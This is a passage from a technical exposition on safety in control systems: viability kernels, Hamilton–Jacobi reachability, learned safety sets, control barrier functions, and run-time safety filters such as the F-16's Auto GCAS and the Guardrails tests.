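The numbers are also exit times, in that the cart leaves the safe set within that many steps whatever the motor does. When the cart moves right, the condition for staying in the kernel is x + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 4, the whole-number counterpart of the braking parabola. The size of the kernel also depends on control authority. A motor that could push with strength 2 would add (2, 2) and its mirror image to the kernel, for a total of 19 states. With no motor, only the five states with v = 0 would remain.

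### The greatest fixed point

For any set K of acceptable states, let D(K) be the members of K from which some admissible input leads to a state in K. Starting from the safe set K₀, the algorithm computes D(K₀), D(D(K₀)) and so on. A set with D(K) = K is a *fixed point* of D, and the fixed points are exactly the controlled invariant sets. The 25-state cart has many, including the empty set, the single state (4, 0) and the five states of rest. The viability kernel is the greatest fixed point, which contains all the others. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) defines it this way for finite systems that may involve chance, where an input counts only if every successor with positive probability lies in K.

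The algorithm finds the greatest fixed point because it starts from the whole safe set. Let C be any controlled invariant subset of the safe set. From each state in C, some input keeps the system in C, so the first pass keeps all of C, and so does every later pass for the same reason. The final set therefore contains every such subset, and it is controlled invariant itself. Each pass before the last deletes at least one state, so the algorithm terminates on any finite system.

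With infinitely many states, the algorithm may never finish. Suppose next x = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and the safe set runs from −2 to 2. Without input, x doubles at each step, and the controller can keep it in the safe set forever only if |x| ≤ 1. The first pass shrinks the set to |x| ≤ 1.5, the second to |x| ≤ 1.25 and the third to |x| ≤ 1.125. After k passes the bound is 1 + 1/2ᵏ, so the sets converge to the kernel, but each of them still contains states from which x will eventually leave the safe set whatever the controller does.

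Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the sets always converge to the kernel if the safe set is closed, the set of inputs is closed and bounded, and the next state depends continuously on the current state and the input. The states that remain after k passes are those from which the controller can keep the system safe for k steps, so stopping the algorithm early guarantees safety for only that many steps.

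### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The deletion algorithm gives a yes or no for each state. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which roboticists often use, also gives a margin. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from x to the failure set, or minus the distance to the safe set if x has already failed. The value of a state is

V(x) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ).

The minimum measures how close a trajectory comes to failure, and the best policy makes this minimum as large as possible. The kernel is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0.

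Suppose the original cart starts at the centre of its box, moving at half the speed limit. If the motor's maximum push is 0.1, the cart reaches x = 1.25 even under full braking, so V = −0.25. If the maximum push is 1, the cart is closest to failure at the start, when its speed is 0.5 below the limit, so V = 0.5.

In discrete time, the value satisfies

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state)}.

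*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) builds on this equation. To solve the equation, one starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. This is the deletion algorithm with a value attached to each state, because the states with V ≥ 0 after k rounds are those that survive k passes.

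In continuous time, the rounds become a differential equation. If V(x, T) is the best margin over a horizon of length T, then V(x, 0) = ℓ(x) and

∂V/∂T = min{0, max over u of ∇V·f(x, u)}.

∇V·f(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes as the state moves under input u. If every input makes the margin fall, a longer horizon lowers V; otherwise V stays the same. Once V stops changing as the horizon grows, every state where V is smooth has an input with ∇V·f(x, u) ≥ 0. On the kernel's boundary, this is the tangent condition of the viability theorem.

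Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, give the version with disturbances, in which an opponent always picks the disturbance that lowers V most. They compute what roboticists call the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the opponent can force a failure within a given time.

### The price of a grid

Computers usually solve the equation on a grid. With M points along each of n axes, they must store V at Mⁿ points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) works this out for M = 101. Two state variables need 10,201 points, four need over 100 million, and six need over a trillion, at which size V alone takes up several terabytes. A robot arm has at least two state variables per joint, a position and a velocity, so an arm with seven joints would need about 10²⁸ points. Halving the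 spacing of a six-dimensional grid multiplies the number of points by 64.

Some systems also switch between modes, as a walking robot does when a foot lands. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the computation required grows linearly with the time horizon, quadratically with the number of modes, and exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Exact reachability for such systems is also undecidable in general.

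Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, computed the value function for a racing car. With a simple model of three state variables, the computation took over 38 hours and the result filled 719 megabytes. A more realistic model has six variables: two for position, two for velocity, the heading and the rate of turn. It required a coarser grid, and the computation still took over 115 hours and the result filled 2.4 gigabytes. In simulation, the controller using this grid crashed before finishing three laps because interpolation between the widely spaced points was too inaccurate.

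*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit for grids at five or six state variables and the computing time for small problems at seconds to minutes. Weekly and Bayen's program is much faster. It runs on a graphics processor and solves a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one in 16, so a robot can recompute the set while it moves. But the four-variable grid had only 31 points per axis, or about 920,000 in total, and adding two variables at the same spacing would multiply that total by 961.

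The exponential growth comes from the grid, not the equation. Some methods compute V at individual states without a grid, although Weekly and Bayen point out that these methods don't show the whole boundary. In *Scalable Fixed-Point Framework for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, Park and Osher (2026) note that earlier grid-free methods often need convexity or other special structure, and present a grid-free method whose running time hardly depends on the number of dimensions.

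Gould and colleagues control a simulated car without computing V. Their controller samples many possible input sequences and, for each one, computes a series of boxes that contain every state the car could reach over a short horizon, given stated limits on the disturbances. It then chooses only among sequences whose boxes stay on the track. In 540 simulated runs, the car crashed 26 times, compared with 141 times for a controller that ignored disturbances. In 25 of the 26 crashes, the car had started so close to the edge that it probably had no safe input. Gould and colleagues suspect the remaining crash happened because the method checks safety only up to the horizon, so it can choose a sequence that ends in a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

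### Which way the errors fall

Fine grids take so much computation that engineers often have to use coarser ones, which introduce errors. It matters whether those errors add states to the kernel or leave some out. An *outer approximation* contains the whole kernel and perhaps some states outside it, so it can prove that a state cannot be kept safe but not that it can. An *inner approximation* contains only states in the kernel, though it may miss some, so a controller can rely on it.

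*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes Patrick Saint-Pierre's algorithm, the classic grid method for approximating viability kernels from outside. The algorithm divides time into short steps, replaces the state space with a grid and deletes grid points in the way described above. The successor of a grid point usually falls between grid points, so the algorithm also accepts nearby grid points as successors. The deletions end after finitely many passes, and the result converges to the true kernel as the time step and grid spacing shrink to zero at suitable rates. At any finite spacing, the result generally includes some points outside the kernel.

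*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) computes an inner approximation of the viability kernel by treating the grid error as a disturbance that an opponent picks. The algorithm keeps a grid point only if some single input works against every error. The result is a *discriminating kernel*, the set of states from which the controller can stay in the safe set whatever the disturbance. If the algorithm keeps a grid point, every state in that point's cell is viable. As the grid becomes finer, the disturbance shrinks to zero and the discriminating kernel converges to the viability kernel.

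Suppose a computer calculates each successor 2x + u in the doubling system only to within 0.1. If the algorithm accepts a state when some input works for at least one error in this range, it returns |x| ≤ 1.1, which includes states that are certain to fail. If it accepts a state only when some input works for every error in the range, it returns |x| ≤ 0.9, which leaves out some viable states but includes none that are certain to fail.

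Tabbara and colleagues warn that, for discrete-time systems, standard grid methods at finite resolution can produce a kernel that is neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the true one, and that may label unsafe states as safe. They make a similar objection to Hamilton–Jacobi solvers. Weekly and Bayen call the sets from these solvers certified, but strictly that is true only of sets from the exact solution, which the solver approaches as the grid spacing goes to zero.

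Tabbara and colleagues instead compute a lower and an upper bound on V for each grid cell. They use a limit on how fast nearby states can move apart to list every cell the system might enter in the next step. They calculate the lower bound as if the system enters the worst cell on the list, and the upper bound as if it enters the best. If the lower bound is positive, every state in the cell is safe. If there are finitely many inputs and the upper bound is zero or less, every state in the cell is doomed. Other cells remain undecided.

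Tabbara and colleagues tried this on a *Dubins car*, which moves at constant speed and can only choose how sharply to turn, near a round obstacle. Of 1,728,000 cells, the method certified 973,616 as safe and 464,032 as doomed, and left 17% undecided. They then simulated the car for 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and it never failed.

Splitting the undecided cells settles more of them but uses a lot of memory. For the related task of reaching a target while avoiding failure, the method classified 88% to 98% of the state space in systems with two to four variables. With five variables, it ran out of memory on a laptop with 18 gigabytes after classifying 11.5%.

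### Learning the kernel

To handle more than five or six variables, researchers have used neural networks, mostly within *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns a policy that maximises a sum of rewards. Weekly and Bayen note that a learned value function is fast to query but harder to certify than a grid solution. Some guarantees still hold, but they depend on how well the program has learned.

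*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies entropy regularisation, a common technique that gives a policy a bonus for spreading its choices over many actions. A policy that must stay in the kernel has few permitted actions near the boundary, so the bonus pushes it towards the interior, where, as Aubin observed, regulation is more robust.

The learning program does not know where the kernel is, so it penalizes failures. Massiani and colleagues prove that if the penalty is above some finite level, the optimal policy's most probable action is safe in every viable state. The policy is random and gives every action some probability, so it is never completely safe, but a large enough penalty makes unsafe actions as improbable as desired. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and no disturbances, and it applies only to the optimal policy, which training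 may not reach.

The required size of the simplest penalty grows exponentially with the longest time the system can spend outside the kernel before it fails, because reinforcement learning gives less weight to distant events. In Agrawal and Panagou's example, exit times grow without limit near the kernel, so any fixed penalty could be too small for some states from which failure is unavoidable.

One test used a pendulum that must not tip beyond 90 degrees. The reward favoured a lean of 40 degrees, where the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum. Policies with a larger entropy bonus kept it closer to upright. Massiani and colleagues then added random noise to the actions and ran 100 trials for each size of bonus. Policies with larger bonuses withstood stronger noise, both on the pendulum and on a simulated one-legged robot. These comparisons are the only evidence for robustness to noise,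 since the theorem does not cover it. The more robust policies also made the robot hop more slowly, and some made it stand still.

**Dyna-style learning.** A policy can also cause failures while it is still learning. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to prevent these. Dyna-style methods learn a model of the system from data and then train the policy partly inside the model. This one also uses the model to train a *safety filter*, which replaces dangerous actions. The filter has to avoid both failures and regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. As more data arrive, the model becomes reliable in more places and the filter allows more actions.

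They tested the method on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. These have 4 and 17 state variables. There were three baselines:

- PPO-Lagrangian limits failures only on average.
- DH-RL learns a safety filter by trial and error in a simulator.
- Infoprop-Dyna learns a model but has no safety mechanism.

Over ten runs per task, the new method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any baseline, and at most one failure per run on CartPole, but Infoprop-Dyna earned higher rewards on both tasks. The guarantee is weaker than membership in a viability kernel because it covers a finite time, holds only with high probability, and carries over to the real system only as far as the learned model is accurate.

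**Monotone viability learning.** Wang and Zhang run the deletion algorithm on recorded data, without a model or new trials. On each pass, they train a network to recognise states from which recorded actions led to a state the previous pass kept, without a violation on the way. Later passes cannot restore a wrongly deleted state, so Wang and Zhang protect states that the recordings show to be safe for long enough.

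The labels are yes or no, which avoids a problem with learning V. Many methods discount the future so that their calculations converge. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the discounted margin then shrinks to zero along every trajectory. Every safe state therefore gets a value of exactly zero, and no lower bound on V can certify it as safe.

Wang and Zhang tested their method, MoViL, on a Dubins car near an obstacle and compared the results with a solution computed on a fine grid. The table shows averages over three runs. FVI and FISOR are earlier methods that learn discounted values, and FVI is also given the car's equations.

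| Method | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

MoViL matched the grid solution best overall. FISOR was the best at not approving unsafe states, but it rejected more than 5% of safe ones.

Wang and Zhang compared MoViL with six baselines, including FISOR, on 17 robot and driving tasks. Each violation adds to a policy's violation score, and the limit was 10. MoViL stayed within the limit on every task and had the lowest average violation score. One baseline, GSCO, also met every limit but earned lower rewards than MoViL on average. MoViL's average violation score was 3% to 4% of the limit, but a controller that always kept the system in the kernel would have a score of zero.

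Wang and Zhang's convergence result also holds for the learned sets if the system has no randomness and the network's error stays below a fixed bound at every state still in the set. Under these conditions, the learned set after k passes contains only states from which the controller can keep the system safe for k steps. Every state from which failure is unavoidable is therefore removed eventually, but some may remain when training stops. The set is also sure to include any region where the recorded policy was likely enough to take actions that kept the system safely within that region. Testing a sample of states cannot confirm that the network's error is below the bound at every state in the set.

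### A cheap test for a stronger property

Kalman's rank test takes very little computation by comparison. A linear system with 14 state variables and 7 inputs could describe the seven-joint arm near one posture. Its matrix [B, AB, …, A¹³B] has 14 rows and 98 columns, and a computer can build it and find its rank with fewer than 40,000 multiplications. The grid for the viability kernel has 10²⁸ points. Being able to stay in a region is a weaker property than being able to move freely within it, but it can be far harder to check.

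The difficulty comes from the edges of the safe set and the limits on the inputs, both of which the rank test ignores. Without them, a linear system behaves the same at every scale, so one calculation settles the question for all states. Checking whether the state can stay in a region is also easy when the region is a subspace. Each pass of the deletion algorithm that changes anything then removes at least one dimension, so a system with n state variables needs at most n such passes. Once the region has edges, the answer differs from state to state, and the algorithm has to trace a boundary. The rank test also no longer settles controllability if the state must remain inside a box on the way and the inputs have limits.

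Viability kernels are hard to compute even for linear systems once there are constraints. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) lists several ways to approximate them. One uses ellipsoids, which give only a crude approximation. Another pieces several ellipsoids together, but its accuracy deteriorates quickly as the time horizon grows.

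Much of the computation comes from requiring the largest region. Checking a region already proposed can take much less. For the cart with a strong enough motor, one line of algebra showed that the controller can keep the state in the disc x² + v² ≤ 1.

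## Control barrier functions and safety filters

The disc x² + v² ≤ 1 was easy to check because a single quantity, x² + v², never increases under the rule u = −x − v. A *control barrier function* generalises this approach. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly on the region, together with a condition on how fast h may fall. A computer can check the condition at the current state alone, many times a second, so engineers use it to correct commands from pilots, robots and learned controllers in real time.

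### The condition on h

Let C be the set where h(x) ≥ 0, with h = 0 on its boundary. Ames and colleagues call h a control barrier function if, at every state in some domain containing C, an admissible input achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes under that input, ∇h·x'. The α on the right-hand side is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h or α(h) = 10h.

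With α(h) = h, the margin h may fall at a rate of up to 0.8 where h is 0.8, but only up to 0.1 where h is 0.1, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. The state can therefore move freely deep inside C but has to slow its approach as it nears the edge. Along any trajectory that obeys the condition, h(t) is at least h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches zero. Outside C, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so h has to rise. If noise or a model error pushes the state out, a controller that still obeys the condition brings it back towards C.

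Barrier certificates, introduced in the 2000s to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, impose a stricter condition. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increasing along a trajectory. With h = −B, this means dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so the state can never get closer to the boundary (as measured by h) than it was at the start. The first extensions to systems with inputs kept this requirement. The function α relaxes it everywhere except on the boundary, where the condition is still Nagumo's.

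By the main theorem, if h is a control barrier function and its gradient is non-zero on the boundary of C, then every Lipschitz controller whose inputs satisfy the condition keeps C forward invariant. The gradient assumption rules out functions such as h = x³, for which the gradient form of Nagumo's test also fails. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) uses this function with the system x' = −1. Then dh/dt = −3h^(2/3), so the condition holds for all x ≥ 0 with α(h) = 3h^(2/3), even though the state leaves the set.

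Konda and colleagues drop the gradient assumption. Instead, they restrict α and impose the inequality outside C as well as inside it. They compare h with a number w that starts at 0 and obeys w' = −α(w). If no solution for w ever becomes negative, h cannot become negative. For α(w) = w, the only solution is w = 0, so the set is safe. The steeper α(w) = 3|w|^(2/3) also allows w = −t³, which is how x³ becomes negative. This version also covers sets with no interior, such as single points and closed orbits.

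The converse theorem shows that, for bounded sets, the condition is no stronger than invariance itself. Suppose C is compact (closed and bounded), the gradient of h is non-zero on the boundary, and some Lipschitz control law keeps C forward invariant. Then h is a control barrier function on C, whichever such function was chosen to describe the set. To see why, consider the fastest rate at which h falls under the control law among states in C with h at most r. This rate is finite because C is compact, and by Nagumo's theorem h does not fall at all when r = 0. Any suitable increasing function of r that is at least as large as this rate for every r can serve as α.

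### Changing an input as little as possible

Suppose the input enters the equations linearly, as x' = f(x) + g(x)u. Then dh/dt is linear in u too, and the condition takes the form

c + d·u ≥ 0, where c = ∇h·f + α(h) and d = ∇h·g.

At any given state, c and d are known numbers. The inequality divides the possible inputs into two halves with a flat border, and one half is allowed. If a pilot or a planning program proposes an input u₀, the least intrusive correction is the allowed input closest to it:

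minimise |u − u₀|² subject to c + d·u ≥ 0.

This is a *quadratic program*. If u₀ is allowed, the answer is u₀ itself. Otherwise the closest allowed input lies on the border, in the direction d from u₀, so u = u₀ + sd for some number s. Substituting this into c + d·u = 0 gives s = −(c + d·u₀)/|d|². Both cases fit into one formula:

u = u₀ + max{0, −(c + d·u₀)} d/|d|².

Limits on the inputs add constraints, and the simple formula may then fail. If the limits are linear, a standard solver still finds the answer quickly.

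Take the cart again, moving right with a motor of strength a = 0.5. The curved edge of its kernel consists of the states from which full braking stops it exactly at the end of the track. A natural choice for h is therefore the distance left over after such a stop:

h = 1 − x − v²/(2a) = 1 − x − v².

Its rate of change is −v − 2vu. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes −v − 2vu ≥ −h, or

u ≤ ½(h/v − 1).

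The table shows the limit for a cart moving at speed 0.5.

| Position x | Margin h | Highest permitted push u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 (full braking) |

If the driver demands full power, the program halves it at the centre of the track, allows only coasting at x = 0.25 and imposes full braking at x = 0.75, the last point at which full braking still works. If the driver brakes gently at the centre, the program changes nothing. Since h is never negative in the kernel, the limit never falls below −0.5, so the motor can always meet it.

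The choice of α determines how early the corrections begin. With α(h) = 10h, the program does not correct this cart's input until h drops below 0.1. Under the older requirement dh/dt ≥ 0, the limit is u ≤ −0.5 at every position, so a cart would have to brake fully as soon as it moved to the right.

All of this assumes that the computer updates the input continuously. Panja (2024), in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*, warns that a controller can satisfy the condition at every update and still violate it between updates. Suppose the cart's computer updates once per unit of time. At x = 0 and v = 0.5, it allows a push of 0.25. One unit later the cart is at 0.625 with speed 0.75, and even with full braking it stops at 1.19, past the end of the track.

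### Monitor, fallback policy and intervention rule

The quadratic program is one kind of *safety filter*, a mechanism that sits between a primary controller and the machine and replaces dangerous commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on such filters, which aerospace engineers call run time assurance. A filter needs a monitor that checks whether the system is about to leave the region where it can be kept safe, a *fallback policy* that supplies safe inputs, and a rule that sets when and how strongly to intervene and when to hand control back.

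The filter doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so that controller can be a person or a neural network that nobody can verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter therefore gets no harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again each time they update that controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

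In the *Simplex architecture*, the intervention rule is a switch. The primary controller has full command until the monitor detects an imminent violation, and then the fallback policy takes over completely. If the primary controller regains command as soon as the danger clears, the two may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Many designs therefore keep the fallback active until a separate release condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

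The monitor can check a state without the viability kernel by simulating what would happen if the fallback policy took over now. The state passes if the simulated trajectory meets all the constraints for some time T and ends in a small set where the fallback is known to keep the system for ever, such as states where a car is parked or an aircraft is circling at a safe height. The states that pass form a controlled invariant set, because the fallback keeps the system among them. Each check requires one simulated trajectory instead of a grid over the whole state space.

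The monitor accepts a smaller region than the viability kernel. If the cart's fallback brakes at only half the motor's strength, the monitor accepts speeds up to 0.71 at the centre of the track, whereas the kernel extends to 1. This error is on the safe side as long as the simulation is accurate, but predictions get worse as T grows. A simulation that checks the constraints only at discrete times can also miss a brief violation between checks.

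### Two filters on fighter jets

The US Air Force's F-16s carry a Simplex filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service in autumn 2014. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, who can black out in tight turns. The monitor compares the path of a simulated recovery with a digital map of the terrain, plus safety buffers. If the path meets the terrain or its buffer, the fallback policy rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

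In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

We can't infer a success rate from this one rescue. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a reliability of 98%, which increased test pilots' trust in the system. That would be far too low for an aircraft's only protection, but Auto GCAS acts only when the pilot has already failed to. It stays off during landing and refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also switch it off.

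The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which is a reason to rank non-interference above preventing collisions. To find out what counts as needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery counts as free of nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

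Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a gentler filter on the VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their filter, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

u = (1 − λ)·(pilot) + λ·(fallback), with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest margin along the simulated fallback trajectory, and β sets how sharply the filter takes over. λ rises from near 0 far inside the safe region to 1 on the boundary. The fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees. The method works even though the model has eight state variables, too many for a grid. Guardrails also avoids computing the gradient of h, which takes a lot of computation when h itself comes from a simulation.

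Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft never went below the floor, above the ceiling or across the virtual fence. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the filter limited only the commanded value and the actuators overshot. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ fluctuated. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and the filter had no constraint to prevent this.

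Singletary and colleagues describe the guarantees as formal, but the proof concerns a simplified aircraft, modeled as a point mass that flies exactly where its nose points, in still air. The flights are good evidence that the method can work despite these simplifications. They don't show how well it would work with an AI pilot, since a human flew every test.

Both fallbacks are very limited manoeuvres. Neither could steer the aircraft to an arbitrary state, and neither has to.

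### Inputs that are too weak or act too late

A safety filter's quadratic program sometimes has no solution. In Agrawal and Panagou's system x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and the safe set x ≤ 2, the obvious choice of barrier function is h = 2 − x. At x = 2, h falls at a rate of at least 1 whatever the input, so no input satisfies the barrier condition.

More worryingly, the program can still have a solution after failure has become unavoidable. With α(h) = h, it has a solution at every x up to 1.5, but the kernel ends at x = 1. Between x = 1 and x = 1.5, the controller satisfies its inequality at each moment while the state moves towards a failure that no input can prevent.

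Agrawal and Panagou repair this by building a smaller set. They define

b(x) = min over u of [dh/dt + α(h)].

Where b ≥ 0, even the worst admissible input satisfies the original condition, so the controller only has to keep b from becoming negative. If the limits on u make that impossible as well, the designer repeats the step for b or chooses a different α.

In this example, α(h) = 2h gives b = 3 − 3x, so the new set is x ≤ 1, exactly the kernel. With α(h) = h the set is x ≤ ½, which is valid but smaller than necessary. With α(h) = 3h it is x ≤ 1.25, which still contains states from which no control can keep the system safe, so the designer must repeat the construction. The method doesn't show in advance which α to use.

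In other systems, the input has no immediate effect on h. If the cart's designer simply takes h = 1 − x, the distance to the end of the track, then dh/dt = −v. The motor changes v, not x, so u doesn't appear and the quadratic program has nothing to adjust. A common remedy, which Ames and colleagues develop for any number of derivatives, is to control a combination of h and its rate of change. For the cart, let

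k = dh/dt + h = 1 − x − v.

If k stays non-negative, then dh/dt ≥ −h and the cart stays on the track. The rate of change of k is −v − u, which depends on the input u.

Ames and colleagues apply this to a simulated robot walking over stepping stones. The robot's foot only has to be on a stone at the end of each step, but a barrier function's condition must hold at every moment. They therefore keep the moving foot inside one circle and outside another, with the circles positioned so that any path the foot takes between them ends on the stone.

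The remedy doesn't account for limits on the inputs. Where k = 0, the cart has to brake with strength at least v. At x = 0.25 and v = 0.75, it needs a braking strength of 0.75, but the motor can supply only 0.5. The program then has no solution, even though full braking would stop the cart safely at x = 0.81. Whether the program has a solution therefore doesn't establish whether the system can be kept safe. The result is reliable only if h describes a set that the available inputs can keep the system inside, as 1 − x − v² does for this cart.

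### Constraints that conflict

Constraints that are each easy to meet alone can be impossible to meet together. Suppose the cart must stay on the track and always move right at a speed of at least 0.2. It could do this forever on an endless track, and it could stop in time if there were no minimum speed. But on a finite track, keeping to the minimum speed eventually takes it off the end. In general, the intersection of two controlled invariant sets may not be controlled invariant, although their union is.

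If each constraint has its own barrier function with α(h) = h, the conflict appears as two incompatible limits on u. At speed 0.2, the minimum-speed constraint requires u ≥ 0, but past x = 0.76 the end-of-track constraint requires u < 0, so the program has no solution. It is then too late to look for a compromise, because the constraints conflicted from the start.

A fixed-wing aircraft has a similar problem because it can't stop in front of a fence. Guardrails sets h to the smallest of the separate constraint margins and checks one fallback manoeuvre against all the constraints at once. A level turn, for instance, avoids the fence without changing altitude. If no single manoeuvre satisfies every constraint from a given state, the filter treats that state as unsafe and intervenes before the aircraft reaches it.

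### Safe but stuck

A filter may also keep a system safe but stop it from ever doing its job. For example, suppose a robot that can move in any direction on a flat surface has to reach the origin, and a round pillar of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). The primary controller always steers the robot straight towards the goal. If the robot starts at (5, 0), directly behind the pillar, it moves left until it touches the pillar at (4, 0). There the filter removes the part of the command that points into the pillar, which is the whole command, so the robot stays there for ever. If it starts slightly to one side, it slides round the pillar and reaches the goal.

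Better tuning can't remove the problem entirely. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) draws on earlier work to show that if the failure set has a bounded piece, such as a pillar, no Lipschitz feedback rule can avoid it and also bring the system to the goal from every safe state. The system passes the pillar on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and under a rule without jumps, it never reaches the goal from some points in between. The result doesn't cover a controller with memory that selects one side and keeps to it.

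Control theorists measure progress towards a goal with a *control Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. At every state other than the goal, some input makes V decrease. Ames and colleagues put V and h into one quadratic program, but allow V to fall short of its required rate of decrease, with a penalty for the shortfall. When the two requirements conflict, the controller sacrifices progress to maintain safety.

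*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) determines when no such sacrifice is necessary. For a compact safe set with the goal in its interior, the paper calls V and h strictly compatible if some input lowers V at every state other than the goal and, on the boundary, a single input both lowers V and raises h. Under a mild condition near the goal, a strictly compatible pair exists exactly when one function can certify both safety and stability, falling towards the goal everywhere and taking a constant value on the boundary of the safe set. If no such function exists, every choice of V and h conflicts at some state.

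Hobbs and colleagues give a function of this kind for the cart with the rule u = −x − v: V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v². It decreases at the rate 0.2x² + 2v², so a cart that starts in the ellipse V ≤ 1 stays there and approaches rest at the centre. The ellipse fits inside the box, but the motor needs a strength of about 1.3 to follow the rule everywhere in the ellipse.

### What a missing barrier function proves

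Finding a barrier function is often hard, and it is tempting to treat a failed search as a sign that the system can't be kept safe. For unbounded sets, this can be wrong even if the search fails for a good reason. Mestres and Cortés give the system

x' = xy + 1, y' = −y + u,

with the safe set x ≥ 0. On the boundary x = 0, x rises at rate 1 whatever y and u are, so the state can never leave. The obvious function h = x is nevertheless not a control barrier function. At x = 1 and y = −100, it falls at a rate of 99, and at y = −1,000 it falls at 999. The condition allows only one limit, α(1), for all states with h = 1, and no finite number is large enough.

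The function h = xeʸ describes the same set and works as a barrier function. With u = 0 its rate of change is eʸ, which is always positive. So the failure of h = x doesn't show that the set is unsafe or that it lacks a barrier function. With a compact set, one suitable h can't fail while another works, because the converse theorem covers every suitable h.

Mestres and Cortés prove that an unbounded safe set has a barrier function in several broad cases, for example if the system, h and a safe controller are all polynomials. Their theorem doesn't cover x' = eˣ sin x with the safe set where sin x ≥ 0, even though the state can't leave that set. The set consists of separate intervals, and x' = 0 at both ends of each.

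They close the gap by changing the definition. In an *extended control barrier function*, the permitted rate of decrease may also grow with the distance |x| of the state from the origin:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h, |x|).

On the boundary α is still zero, so the condition still guarantees safety. In the example with h = x, the choice α = h√(x² + y²) works because xy + 1 ≥ −x√(x² + y²) when x ≥ 0. In general, if some Lipschitz controller keeps the state in C, then every h that describes C and has a non-zero gradient on the boundary is an extended control barrier function.

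So if such an h fails the extended condition for every α, no Lipschitz controller can keep the state in C, though a discontinuous one might. Mestres and Cortés construct an example on a disc, using a system that is nonlinear in the input. Every state has a suitable input, but the suitable inputs form two separate groups, and any controller has to jump from one to the other. This is the difference between Clark's weaker and stronger forms of controlled invariance.

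In practice, searches cover only a small class of functions. One method that Ames and colleagues describe looks for a polynomial h of fixed degree and tries to write each expression that must be nonnegative as a sum of squares. Researchers have used it to find barrier functions for lane keeping and cruise control. The search problem isn't convex, so the method holds some unknowns fixed while it solves for the others, then swaps them. If it finds nothing, a polynomial of higher degree may still work, or one of the same degree that the search missed.

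A proof that no controller can hold one set does not rule out holding another. For Agrawal and Panagou's system, no function can certify the set x ≤ 2, but the function 1 − x certifies the set x ≤ 1.

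## Disturbances, opponents and delay

In most of the examples so far, the controller's input is the only outside influence on the system. Real carts also meet gusts of wind, and real cars share the road with other drivers. The equation of motion then becomes

x' = f(x, u, d),

where d is the disturbance. The controller at best knows the set D of values that d can take.

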